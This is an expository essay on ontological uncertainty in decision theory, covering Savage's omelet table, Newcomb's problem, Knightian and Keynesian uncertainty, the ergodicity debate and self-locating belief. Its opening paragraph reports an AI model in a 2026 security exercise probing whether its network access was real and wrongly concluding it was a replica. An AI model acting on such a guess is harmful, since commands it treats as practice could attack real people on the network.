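# Ontological Uncertainty About Self and World in Decision-Making Agents

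## What the standard theory of choice assumes about the chooser

Ontological uncertainty is an agent's doubt about which entities, kinds and possibilities exist, including doubt about the agent itself. It differs from doubt about which of several known possibilities is actual, such as whether tomorrow will be wet or dry. An AI model was in doubt about its own situation in a security exercise that Anthropic described in 2026. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was working inside a full replica. A command that is harmless practice in a replica is an attack on strangers on the real network, so an agent in that position can know a great deal about the machines in front of it and still not know which of the two it is doing.

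Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it lacks some of the relevant facts. An agent is anything that chooses among options based on beliefs and goals. It can be a person, an organisation or a program. The standard theory copes well with doubt about ordinary facts, such as whether it will rain. It can also handle some doubt about whether something is real or a replica, since a careful designer could list both possibilities and assign each a probability. This approach stops working when the agent hasn't thought of the possibility that matters, or when it can't tell which of several similar agents it is. It also runs into trouble when the agent's own choice is one of the unknowns.

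### Savage's decision table

Most economists and philosophers start from the version of the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) illustrates it with a cook making an omelet. The cook finds five good eggs already broken into a bowl and, beside it, a sixth that is still whole and may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened.

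| Act | Egg is good (probability 0.8) | Egg is rotten (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (5) | no omelet, five good eggs lost (−1) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (4) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (3) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost (2) | five-egg omelet (4) |

In a decision table, the rows are acts and the columns are states. Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves "no relevant aspect undescribed", and a consequence as anything that may happen to the person. An act assigns a consequence to each state, and two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one act. The states must be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, a condition that the textbook *Decision Theory* builds into its general table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) also describes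 states as features of the world that the agent has no control over.

The numbers in brackets are utilities, which measure how much the cook values each outcome. The probabilities and the first two rows of utilities come from *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*. The lecture leaves out throwing the egg away, for which 2 and 4 are plausible values if the cook hates waste. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all the states, of the probability of the state times the utility of what the act yields there:

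EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(consequence of the act in that state)

- Bowl: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8
- Saucer: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8
- Throw away: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4

The cook should therefore keep the egg, and may break it into either vessel.

Savage derived this rule from seven conditions on a person's preferences. He proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if multiplying probabilities by utilities and adding the results. Most of the conditions require consistency. For instance, preferences must not run in a circle. Another condition rests on what Savage called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican candidate were going to win, and would also buy it if the Democrat were, should buy it without waiting for the election. The resulting probabilities are personal. They measure how confident this cook is that the egg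 is good, and another reasonable cook may give a different figure.

Evidence changes the probabilities by Bayes's rule. The new probability of a state is its old probability times the probability of the observation in that state, divided by the overall probability of the observation. Suppose the cook lowers the egg into water, where good eggs sink nine times in ten and rotten ones three times in ten. If the egg sinks, the probability that it is good rises to (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.92, and the bowl scores 4.54 against 3.92 for the saucer. If the egg floats, the probability falls to 0.08 / 0.22, or about 0.36, and the saucer scores highest at 3.36, just above 3.27 for throwing the egg away. In both cases the evidence only moves probability between columns already in the table and cannot add a new column.

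### What the cook must already know

Savage saw that a list of states can be too short. The cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage therefore used four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. He thought it obvious that this method works quite generally. It does work for any doubt the cook can put into words, but the cook can't add states for a possibility that has never occurred to them. Without the assumption that someone has listed the states in advance, the chooser can be unsure what the possibilities are.

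The cook also cannot solve the problem by making the list enormous. At the limit, the table would have to pair every policy for a whole life with every possible history of the universe. Savage called this demand "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can plan even a picnic that way, and suspected that "the history of the universe" was too vague an idea for states to describe. People instead work with what Savage called small worlds, which lump together states that a finer description would separate. Savage could offer no sharp rule for picking a small world and left the choice to judgment and experience.

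A badly chosen small world can satisfy all the consistency conditions and still give wrong probabilities. Savage's character Jones is deciding whether to buy a convertible, which will be worth having mainly if Jones takes a long holiday somewhere warm. Suppose Jones gives the holiday a probability of 0.5 and values the car at 3 units with the holiday and 1 unit without it. An observer tries to infer Jones's beliefs from bets in which the car is the prize. Jones will be keener to win the car in the state where it is worth more, so the observer will infer a probability of (0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75 for the holiday. Savage thought the risk of being misled in this way was remote, but he had no practical test for it and found that "ground for caution".

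The table also leaves out who is choosing and when. Savage's theory makes no formal reference to time, and it treats a chain of decisions as the choice of a single policy, a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do in every situation that might come up. "Break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" is one act, which the person picks "now", once and for all. Imagine two cooks in identical kitchens, both of whom know that the egg in the left-hand kitchen is rotten and the egg in the right-hand kitchen is good. Each has a complete description of both eggs, but neither knows which kitchen they are in, so neither knows whether to reach for the saucer. This is self-locating uncertainty, doubt about who, when or where one is. Philosophers represent it with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with an individual and a time marked in them.

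The standard theory also assumes that the act comes from outside the world it describes. The columns describe the egg, and no column describes the cook deciding. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and observes it only through the screen. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he rules out the ones that do not fit what he sees. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. A real agent is embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it acts on, and its choice is one more fact about that world. Such an agent can be unsure what it is and what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take.

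The theory also assumes that the cook has finished thinking before choosing. Savage noted that a person who meets its logical requirements cannot be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that can be proved or disproved, and could give the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand. Savage still lists the digits of pi among the things a person may be unsure of, but calls the case "a little anomalous" because thinking hard enough would remove the doubt. Savage doubted that anyone could build a fully formal theory of probability for mathematical conjectures. Bruno de Finetti, the probabilist on whose work the book draws, was more hopeful. An agent that has not worked out everything its beliefs imply faces logical uncertainty, which is doubt about what follows from things it already knows.

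### Newcomb's problem and the two rules

A decision table is set up wrongly if the agent's acts affect its states, which are meant to be beyond the agent's control. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student deciding whether to study lists "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states. Not studying is more fun whether or not the student passes, so the student concludes that studying is pointless. The student overlooks that studying raises the chance of passing, say from 0.2 to 0.9. If the utilities of passing and failing are 1 and −8 with study, and 5 and −2 without, then studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has an expected utility of −0.6.

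Decision theorists agree that the states must be independent of the acts, but they disagree about what kind of independence is needed. The disagreement is sharpest in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and that *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced to philosophy. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box. The transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and the opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone, so nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

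| Act | Million in opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theory values an act by what one should expect on learning that one does it. It weights each state by its probability given the act, P(state | act), which equals P(state and act) / P(act). Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019), and let utility be proportional to money:

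- Opaque box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Evidential decision theory favors taking one box by a wide margin. One box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory values an act by what it would cause. Because the choice has no effect on the contents, the probability that the million is there, call it q, is the same for both acts:

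- Opaque box only: q × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by exactly 1,000 whatever q is, and the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this rule to a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked out in 1978. They replaced the probability of the state given the act with the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do this, that state would obtain." David Lewis later averaged over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the agent's acts. The formulations lead to the same choice in ordinary cases, including Newcomb's problem.

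The argument for taking one box is that people who do so almost always leave with a million, while people who take both almost always leave with a thousand. Causal theorists reply that the one-boxers were lucky in what they were offered. Their real choice was between 1,000,000 and 1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. A friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both, whether the box was full or empty.

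Nozick argued for taking both boxes with the example of a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also produces a taste for scholarship. The son would prefer to be an academic, but he becomes a baseball player because choosing academia would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the choice cannot change who the father was. But he also warned that an easy case does not settle a hard one just because the two are similar, since whatever makes the hard case hard may also change the right answer. In 1974, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* published Nozick's count of the first 148 letters from readers of *Scientific American*. Of these readers, 89 favored taking one box, 37 favored taking both, and most of the rest thought the set-up impossible. Philosophers have still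 not reached a consensus on which choice is right.

The two rules also disagree in cases without an uncanny predictor. Two prisoners must each decide, separately, whether to confess. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if both stay silent, they serve one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight. A prisoner who is 80% confident that a like-minded partner will make the same choice expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years given that he stays silent, and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years given that he confesses. The evidential rule therefore favours silence, while the causal rule favours confessing because it shortens his sentence whatever his partner does.

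Philosophers disagree about whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own acts. The evidential formula divides by P(act), so it requires the agent to assign a probability to the act it is considering. Isaac Levi objected that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent has no degrees of belief about an act while still deciding whether to do it. James Joyce replied that a deliberating agent may have such beliefs, and that causal decision theory does not need them.

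Ellery Eells argued that the evidential rule, properly applied, recommends taking both boxes. The agent's beliefs and desires cause both the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice. An agent that already knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the forecast from its choice, so the probability of the million is the same whichever act it considers, and taking both boxes has an expected payoff 1,000 higher. Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents do not know their own minds this well, and that a theory of rational choice should give them correct advice too. For those agents, the choice can still be evidence about what is in the box, and the evidential rule can recommend leaving the thousand.

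## Risk, unmeasured uncertainty and not knowing what exists

The agent in Newcomb's problem faces a hard choice, but its decision table is complete. Many agents have incomplete tables, either because they lack sound probabilities or because some of the columns are missing. Economists and philosophers have names for these gaps but do not all use them in the same way.

### From known odds to missing possibilities

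A roulette player does not know where the ball will land but knows the odds on every number. Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, called this risk and kept "uncertainty" for doubt that nobody can measure. A manufacturer who wonders whether a larger factory will pay for itself faces Knight's uncertainty. The manufacturer knows the possible outcomes, a profit or a loss of some size, but there is no long record of similar factories in similar conditions from which to work out the odds.

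An agent is unaware of an outcome when the outcome is missing from its list of possibilities. *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) gives the example of the tsunami and nuclear meltdown in Japan, which most people would have left out of their plans. An unaware agent has not thought of the outcome, which is different from thinking it unlikely. Unawareness is relative to an agent, so another agent who has thought of the outcome can sometimes point it out. An agent may also suspect that its list is incomplete without knowing what is missing, which Oliver Walker and Simon Dietz call "conscious unawareness".

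John Maynard Keynes made a stronger claim in a 1937 article. He said that roulette was not uncertain in his sense and that even the weather was only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention, for which he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The price of copper seems to fit Knight's definition, since anyone can list the possible prices. The invention is harder to fit, because a radio manufacturer in 1937 could not have listed the transistor among the things that might make valves obsolete. Anyone able to describe a transistor in detail would have more or less invented it. Economists who follow Keynes conclude that some outcomes are impossible to know or list in advance, even in principle. This is Keynesian uncertainty, one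 of the two main senses of "ontological uncertainty" in economics.

The other sense comes from Lane and Maxfield (2005). *Ontological uncertainty and innovation* distinguishes doubt about whether a statement is true, doubt about what it means, and ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about what kinds of entities exist and how they can interact. The paper studies a new market for distributed control, a technology that lets devices coordinate without a central controller. A company entering such a market may be wrong about what its own product is for, and a firm it takes for a customer may turn out to be a partner or a rival. These mistakes concern the present as well as the future, and the company may correct some of them by dealing with the other firms. Much of the paper is therefore about how relationships between firms produce new ideas about what a technology is. Discussion can do less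 to reduce Keynesian uncertainty, because in 1937 it would not have added the transistor to the list of possibilities.

The meanings of these labels vary. In *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, Devereaux and Koppl (2024) use "Knightian uncertainty" for possibilities that nobody could have stated beforehand, which is much closer to Keynes's claim than to the manufacturer's problem.

### Whether one probability function can cover them all

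Many Bayesians hold that a single probability function, spread over a rich enough set of states, can represent every kind of uncertainty. Bradley and Drechsler tested this view by sorting uncertainty along three dimensions. An agent may be uncertain about what is possible, what is the case or what is desirable. It may be uncertain about the actual world or about what would happen if things were different. The severity of its uncertainty may range from mild, where it knows enough to make a precise judgement, to complete ignorance. They concluded that an agent can often turn one kind of uncertainty into another, but only by making it more severe.

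Under Savage's theory, an agent supplies a personal probability where it has no measured one, so Knight's uncertainty seems the easiest kind to convert to risk. In 1961, however, Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which most people do not choose as if they had assigned such a probability. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet pays 100 dollars if the ball drawn has a winning colour.

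| Bet | Chance of winning | Expected payoff in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 33.33 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 | between 0 and 66.67 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | between 33.33 and 100 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 66.67 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires P(red) > P(black), while the second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > P(red).

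A strict follower of Savage can reply that these people are making a mistake, but when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave subjects a chance to reconsider, the subjects kept to their choices. Bradley and Drechsler see nothing irrational in such preferences. In their example, a coin has an unknown bias, and an agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or take an even chance of the same prize. On Savage's theory, an agent who is indifferent between heads and tails must also be indifferent between either bet and the even chance. But it seems reasonable to prefer the even chance, because it is the only option whose odds the agent knows.

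Imprecise probabilities allow for this by giving the agent a set of probability functions, one for each hypothesis its evidence permits. For the urn, the set contains every function that gives red 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that such an agent should compare acts by their lowest expected payoff. On this rule, red beats black by 33.33 to 0, and black or yellow beats red or yellow by 66.67 to 33.33, which matches what most people choose. Imprecise probabilities describe Knight's uncertainty well, but they don't determine which decision rule to use. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is very cautious, and an agent that instead averages the lowest and highest expected payoffs is indifferent in both choices.

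An agent can also be unsure what an act would lead to. Someone who takes an umbrella may still get wet, because the umbrella has holes or the wind blows it inside out. The agent can add a state for each of these possibilities, but it will soon be unable or unwilling to list more. It can instead define a state as one in which "if I took the umbrella, I would stay dry" is true. Each act then has a definite outcome in each state again, but the agent needs a probability for that conditional and may have little to base it on. Its uncertainty about outcomes has become a more severe uncertainty about states, as Bradley and Drechsler predict.

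All these methods require a list of states. A set of probability functions can be any size, but every function in it assigns probabilities to the same states.

### Davidson's proposal

Paul Davidson, a leading post-Keynesian economist, tried to define Keynesian uncertainty mathematically as non-ergodicity. In an ergodic system, the long-run average along one history equals the average over all possible states.

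The exact definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011) presents it, has three ingredients. There is a set X of possible states, a measure μ that gives each part of X a size (with 1 for the whole), and a rule T that takes the system from each state to the next. For a quantity f, such as a temperature or a price, the time average along the history that starts at x is

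f*(x) = lim (k → ∞) of (1/k) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tᵏ⁻¹x)]

and the average over all states is f̄ = ∫ f dμ. The system is ergodic if f*(x) = f̄ for every f that has such an average and for almost every starting point x, which means that the exceptions together have size zero. An ergodic system spends a quarter of its time in any region of size 1/4. It also has no separate compartments: nobody can divide X into two regions of positive size between which the system never crosses.

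A pair of coins gives a simple non-ergodic case. Someone draws one of the two from a bag at random and then tosses it for ever. One coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the other lands heads one time in ten. Across both coins heads come up half the time, but along any one history they come up either 90% or 10% of the time. (A similar gap between averages matters for repeated bets, even when the odds are known.)

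Davidson explained his proposal in *A Response to John Kay's Essay on the State of Economics*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. In an ergodic economy, he argued, existing conditions have already settled the future, and anyone with enough past data can calculate the probabilities of future events. He compared this to astronomy, where scientists predict eclipses to within seconds and nothing that Congress or the United Nations does will change the dates. In a non-ergodic economy, people's decisions create the future, and past frequencies are not a reliable guide to it. Keynes did not know ergodic theory, but in 1939 he objected to Jan Tinbergen's statistical methods because economic data "are not homogeneous" over time, and Davidson considered this the same idea.

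On this account, Knight's uncertainty still belongs to an ergodic world, and so do Nassim Taleb's "black swans", rare events with large effects. Such events lie far out in the tail of a fixed distribution, so a long enough record would reveal their odds, but under Keynesian uncertainty no record would be long enough to do so.

Davidson used the distinction to explain things that the usual theory of efficient markets does not. In *Can future systemic financial risks be quantified?* he argued that if everyone could calculate future outcomes with actuarial precision, nobody would default on a loan, and a wave of insolvencies could not happen. People who know that they cannot calculate the future have a reason to hold cash and to sign contracts that fix future payments. This describes well how people behave when they distrust their forecasts, but it does not establish whether ergodicity determines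 which forecasts they should trust.

### The ergodic hierarchy

Ergodicity is the weakest of five properties that mathematicians arrange in a hierarchy. The properties differ in how far a system's past helps to predict its future. Let A and B be regions of X, and let TⁿB be the region that B has become after n steps. Their correlation is

C(TⁿB, A) = μ(TⁿB ∩ A) − μ(B) × μ(A)

If it is zero, learning that the system was in B n steps ago does not change the probability that it is in A now.

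| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ergodic | The average of C over many steps tends to zero, though positive and negative values may cancel out |
| Weak mixing | The average absolute size of C tends to zero |
| Strong mixing | C itself tends to zero as n grows |
| Kolmogorov | The whole remote past, taken together, becomes irrelevant as it recedes |
| Bernoulli | For some division of X into cells, the cell the system is in now is independent of every cell it was in before |

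An ergodic system can be perfectly regular. A pointer that advances around a dial by the same irrational fraction of a turn at every step is ergodic, because in the long run it visits each arc in proportion to the arc's length. But one reading of its position is enough to predict where it will be a thousand steps later, and a small error in that reading stays small. Strong mixing is like stirring whisky into water. If whisky makes up a fifth of the glass, then after enough stirring it makes up very nearly a fifth of every region of the glass, wherever it was poured in.

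The baker's transformation reaches the top level. It acts on a square with sides of length 1 in roughly the way that a baker kneads dough. The baker stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left:

- T(x, y) = (2x, y/2) if x is less than 1/2
- T(x, y) = (2x − 1, y/2 + 1/2) otherwise

A point that starts at (0.6875, 0.25) moves to (0.375, 0.625), then to (0.75, 0.3125), and then to (0.5, 0.65625). If an observer records only whether the point is in the left half (0) or the right half (1), the record begins 1, 0, 1, 1. The starting x, 0.6875, is 0.1011 in binary, so the observer is recording its binary digits, one at each step.

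The rule involves no chance, yet the record looks like a series of coin tosses. The points in the left half both now and at the next step are those with x below 1/4. They fill a quarter of the square, which is 1/2 × 1/2, so the correlation between successive steps is zero. It is also zero between steps any distance apart. An observer who has recorded a million steps still has only an even chance of predicting the next one. Measuring x more finely helps for a while, but the error doubles at every step, so an error of 0.001 grows to about the width of the square after ten steps.

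The baker's transformation is also ergodic. For almost every starting point, the share of time spent in the left half tends to 1/2, the area of that half. The exceptions include the points with x = 0, which never leave the left half, but these points form a line and have no area. In the hierarchy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every Bernoulli system is a Kolmogorov system, every Kolmogorov system is strongly mixing, and all of them are ergodic. The comparison with coin tosses holds for the left and right halves, but the definition does not guarantee it for other ways of dividing the square.

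Darryn Reid, who studies autonomous machines as economic agents, combined Davidson's proposal with this hierarchy and got the nesting wrong. Reid put risk and Knight's uncertainty on the ergodic level, and treated Kolmogorov and Bernoulli systems as lying beyond it, among the non-ergodic systems that he identified with Keynesian uncertainty. The mistake matters because Reid wanted to grade machines by the highest level at which they could survive. Such a scale could still rank environments by how hard they are to predict. But a machine at the top of it would have shown only that it could live with something like coin tosses, whose odds are known and never change. Keynes had said that roulette was not what he meant by uncertainty. (Reid also argued from self-reference, and that argument does not depend on the hierarchy.)

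Correcting the mistake also weakens Davidson's own proposal, because a system can be ergodic without being predictable, and the reverse. The baker's transformation is ergodic, yet its next step is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. The two-coin process is non-ergodic, but a Bayesian can handle it easily. A few dozen tosses will almost certainly show which coin is being used, and past frequencies are then an excellent guide to the future.

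The definitions of ergodicity and non-ergodicity both begin with X, the set of all possible states. Calling a system non-ergodic in the strict sense therefore assumes a complete list of what can happen, but Keynesian uncertainty is the claim that no such list exists.

The two ideas are still connected. Mark Kirstein argues that a model must be non-ergodic to describe novelty and change that arise from within the system. An ergodic system keeps returning arbitrarily close to every state it can reach, whereas an economy that has invented the transistor does not return to a state in which nobody knows of it. Non-ergodicity is therefore necessary for a model of lasting novelty, but it is not sufficient, since the two coins are non-ergodic and involve no novelty.

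### The dispute among Keynes's followers

*A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty* (O'Donnell, 2014) rejected Davidson's approach and proposed to explain uncertainty by the limits of human abilities. O'Donnell objected that nobody could ever find out whether the economy was ergodic, since the definition refers to averages over infinite time. He also accused Davidson of using two conflicting definitions and of misreading Keynes. In O'Donnell's view, Keynes gave up the assumption that people have perfect knowledge, and this did not commit him to any view about ergodicity. *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?* (Olesen, 2016) surveyed the exchange that followed.

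Davidson replied that O'Donnell's objection would apply to every science. He noted that astronomers have not observed the heavens for an infinite time either, yet they predict eclipses correctly, and asked whether these predictions were "just lucky calls". He added that if nobody can know how the economy works, governments have no reason to think that regulating it will help. O'Donnell answered that his argument concerned only economics.

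The eclipses support Davidson's argument less than he thought. They show that people can find reliable regularities in a finite record, which O'Donnell had no need to deny, but not that the heavens are ergodic. In the simplest model, a single planet circling a star never moves from its ellipse to others with the same energy. The model is therefore non-ergodic, yet the planet's position is predictable for as long as the model holds. In *Third contribution to the ergodic/nonergodic critique* (2016), part of his answer to Davidson, O'Donnell similarly objects that a simple model of ergodicity lacks many of the properties that Davidson's approach ascribes to ergodic systems.

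Álvarez and Ehnts (2016), in *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity*, objected to the vocabulary of ergodicity. They pointed out that a chaotic system can be ergodic and still uncertain, and that it is confusing to call a future "predetermined" when it depends on a probability distribution. They also argued that only mathematical models can be ergodic or non-ergodic, and that a real economy is neither. They proposed using the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's distinction between stochastic randomness, which follows some probability law, and nonstochastic randomness, which follows none. In their account, mainstream economists assume stochastic randomness and post-Keynesians assume nonstochastic randomness.

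This distinction is closer to what Keynes wrote, since his complaint was that there was no basis for a probability. J. Barkley Rosser, who also took part in the exchange, thought that Keynes cared most about the lack of a probability distribution, and that his uncertainty concerned both the world and what people can know about it. Olesen was more favorable to Davidson and credited the approach with teaching many economists that an economy does not simply repeat itself. That lesson is sound, but it does not depend on the mathematics of ergodicity. The new distinction also does not address missing outcomes, because a process can lack a probability law even when everyone knows all its possible outcomes.

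Devereaux and Koppl drop the fixed list of states. In the standard economic model of knowledge, all agents share one complete set of states. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents in such a model cannot disagree if they start from the same probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. Devereaux and Koppl replace the shared set with theories that each agent holds from inside the system and must revise as new things appear. In their model, agents can agree to disagree, and no agent's beliefs ever fully match the truth.

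### The catch-all reply

A Bayesian can accept that lists of possible states are incomplete and still defend the single probability function. The agent adds one more state, "anything else", which makes the list exhaustive by definition, and gives it a probability. Bradley and Drechsler doubt that the agent has any way of choosing this probability, but the Bayesian can base it on past frequencies. If five in every hundred past projects ended in a way that nobody had listed, 0.05 is a reasonable figure for the next one. If there are few past cases, the agent can use a range of probabilities instead.

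The method fails at the next step, where the agent has to put a value on what happens in the extra state. Suppose a power company is choosing between a coastal site and an inland site for a new plant. In every state it has listed, the coastal site is worth 10 and the inland site 9. With a catch-all probability of 0.05, the expected utilities are:

- Coastal: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × u(coastal, anything else) = 9.5 + 0.05 × u(coastal, anything else)
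- Inland: 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × u(inland, anything else) = 8.55 + 0.05 × u(inland, anything else)

The company should build inland if the unlisted event would leave the coastal plant more than 19 units worse off than the inland one. A tsunami might well do that, but a landslide in the hills would leave the inland plant worse off. Because "anything else" doesn't specify the event, the company cannot work out the two missing utilities.

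The same gap affects learning. Bayes's rule requires the probability of an observation in each state, and nobody can say how likely a particular tremor or crack in the concrete would be if "anything else" were true. The company can give the catch-all a starting probability, but it has no principled way to update it as evidence comes in.

Imprecise probabilities do not solve this problem, because they leave the utilities unchanged. If the company uses the worst outcome it can imagine in the catch-all term for each site, the two terms are equal and cancel out. The company then chooses the coastal site, as it would have if it had never thought about surprises.

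Bradley and Drechsler accept that an agent can use the rules for imprecise probabilities if it knows every possible consequence and has missed only some of the ways they might come about. It then faces severe uncertainty about which of those consequences each act would bring. If the consequences themselves may be new, Bradley and Drechsler think the uncertainty cannot be reduced to any other kind. They cite the economist Ken Binmore, who held that even consistency is less appealing in such cases, because an agent that stays consistent whatever happens is refusing to admit that its model could be wrong.

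Economists have looked for signs of this kind of uncertainty in the choices people make. David Kreps suggested that agents who expect surprises will prefer to keep their options open, as investors do in Davidson's account when they hold cash. But Bradley and Drechsler note that such theories do not specify how an agent ought to respond. The power company might pay extra for a plant it could later move, but to decide how much, it would need to know what moving the plant would be worth in a situation it cannot describe.

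## Not knowing who, when or where one is

The power company could not list every possibility. An agent that has a complete list and knows which entry is true may still not know what to do, because the entry describes the world but doesn't identify which of its inhabitants is the agent. The two cooks in identical kitchens have this problem.

### The messy shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every trip around the counter, until Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

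Perry argued that no name or description can replace "I" in this explanation. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have led him to check his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". Suppose instead that Perry thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but has forgotten that he shaved and went to a different store. His belief that the bearded philosopher is making a mess is then false, even though his belief that he himself is making a mess is true. "Now" can't be replaced either. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon sits still in his office at noon, and gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

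A sceptic could reply that Perry was merely missing an ordinary fact, such as whose cart held the torn sack. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined a case in which no such fact is missing. Two gods live in the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know everything about their world, but neither knows which god he is. The argument runs as follows:

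1. Each god knows exactly which possible world he lives in.
2. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, so a god who knows which world is actual knows every true proposition.
3. Neither god knows whether he lives on the tallest mountain or the coldest one.
4. Each god therefore lacks some knowledge that is not knowledge of a proposition.

Premise 2 depends on Lewis's definition of a proposition, but the argument still works with a finer definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) restates the argument for any kind of proposition that is true or false for a whole world. Each of the two gods could know every such proposition and still not know which god he was.

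Premise 3 is easier to doubt, since a being that sees everything ought to see where it is looking from. Lewis suggested that the gods might see every part of their world equally well, and so have no viewpoint to recognise. Another of Perry's examples doesn't depend on gods. A bear attacks John while he is hiking with David. Both men believe that the bear is attacking John, but John curls into a ball and David runs for help. Their beliefs about the world match, so the difference in their behaviour seems to come from John's belief that he himself is under attack.

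### The objection that these are puzzles about names

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever replied that such cases are nothing new. They retold the supermarket story with a shopper who is looking for "CK" and keeps walking past Superman. The shopper believes that CK is making a mess, but says nothing to Superman until realising that Superman is CK. Philosophers have known since Gottlob Frege that a person can believe something of an object under one name but not under another. Cappelen and Dever argued that whatever theory explains the Superman case will also explain Perry's.

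The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may show that self-locating beliefs need no new kind of proposition, but it does not show that there are no such beliefs. A theory of names may hold that people believe propositions under different "guises", such as a name or a description. Perry's discovery would then involve a special guise, because no ordinary name or description produces the same behaviour. The two stories also differ in what happens when everyone in the store learns the news. If they learn that CK is Superman, they can all complain to the same man, but if they learn that the messy shopper is John Perry, only Perry will respond by straightening a sack in his own cart, and only if he knows that he is Perry.

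Cappelen and Dever also denied that self-locating beliefs are needed to explain action. Suppose Mike's trousers are on fire. Mike and his friend Andy both believe this, and both want Mike to drop to the ground and roll. Mike rolls and Andy does not, because only Mike can make Mike roll. This explains why two people act differently, but it has more trouble explaining why one person's behavior changes. Suppose Perry has lost his memory and believes that John Perry is making a mess. He wants John Perry to stop and is physically able to straighten the sack, but he does nothing until he learns that he is John Perry. His abilities and wishes are the same before and after. Cappelen and Dever could answer that some unusual agent might act without self-locating beliefs, like a god who closes a door by thinking "the door is closed", but that would not show that people can. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*,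 Perry (2022) maintained that there are, in the sense he had intended.

### Centred worlds and the passage of time

Lewis proposed that beliefs can distinguish between positions within a world. A centred world ⟨w, t, i⟩ is a possible world w with a time t and an individual i marked as its centre. An ordinary proposition holds at every centre in a world or at none, but a centred proposition can be any set of centred worlds, so it can hold at some centres in a world and not at others. For example, "I live on the tallest mountain" is true at ⟨w, t, manna god⟩ and false at ⟨w, t, thunderbolt god⟩. Perry preferred to keep ordinary propositions and to distinguish what a person believes from the mental state through which they believe it. Centred worlds are easier to fit into decision theory because they can serve as the columns of a decision table.

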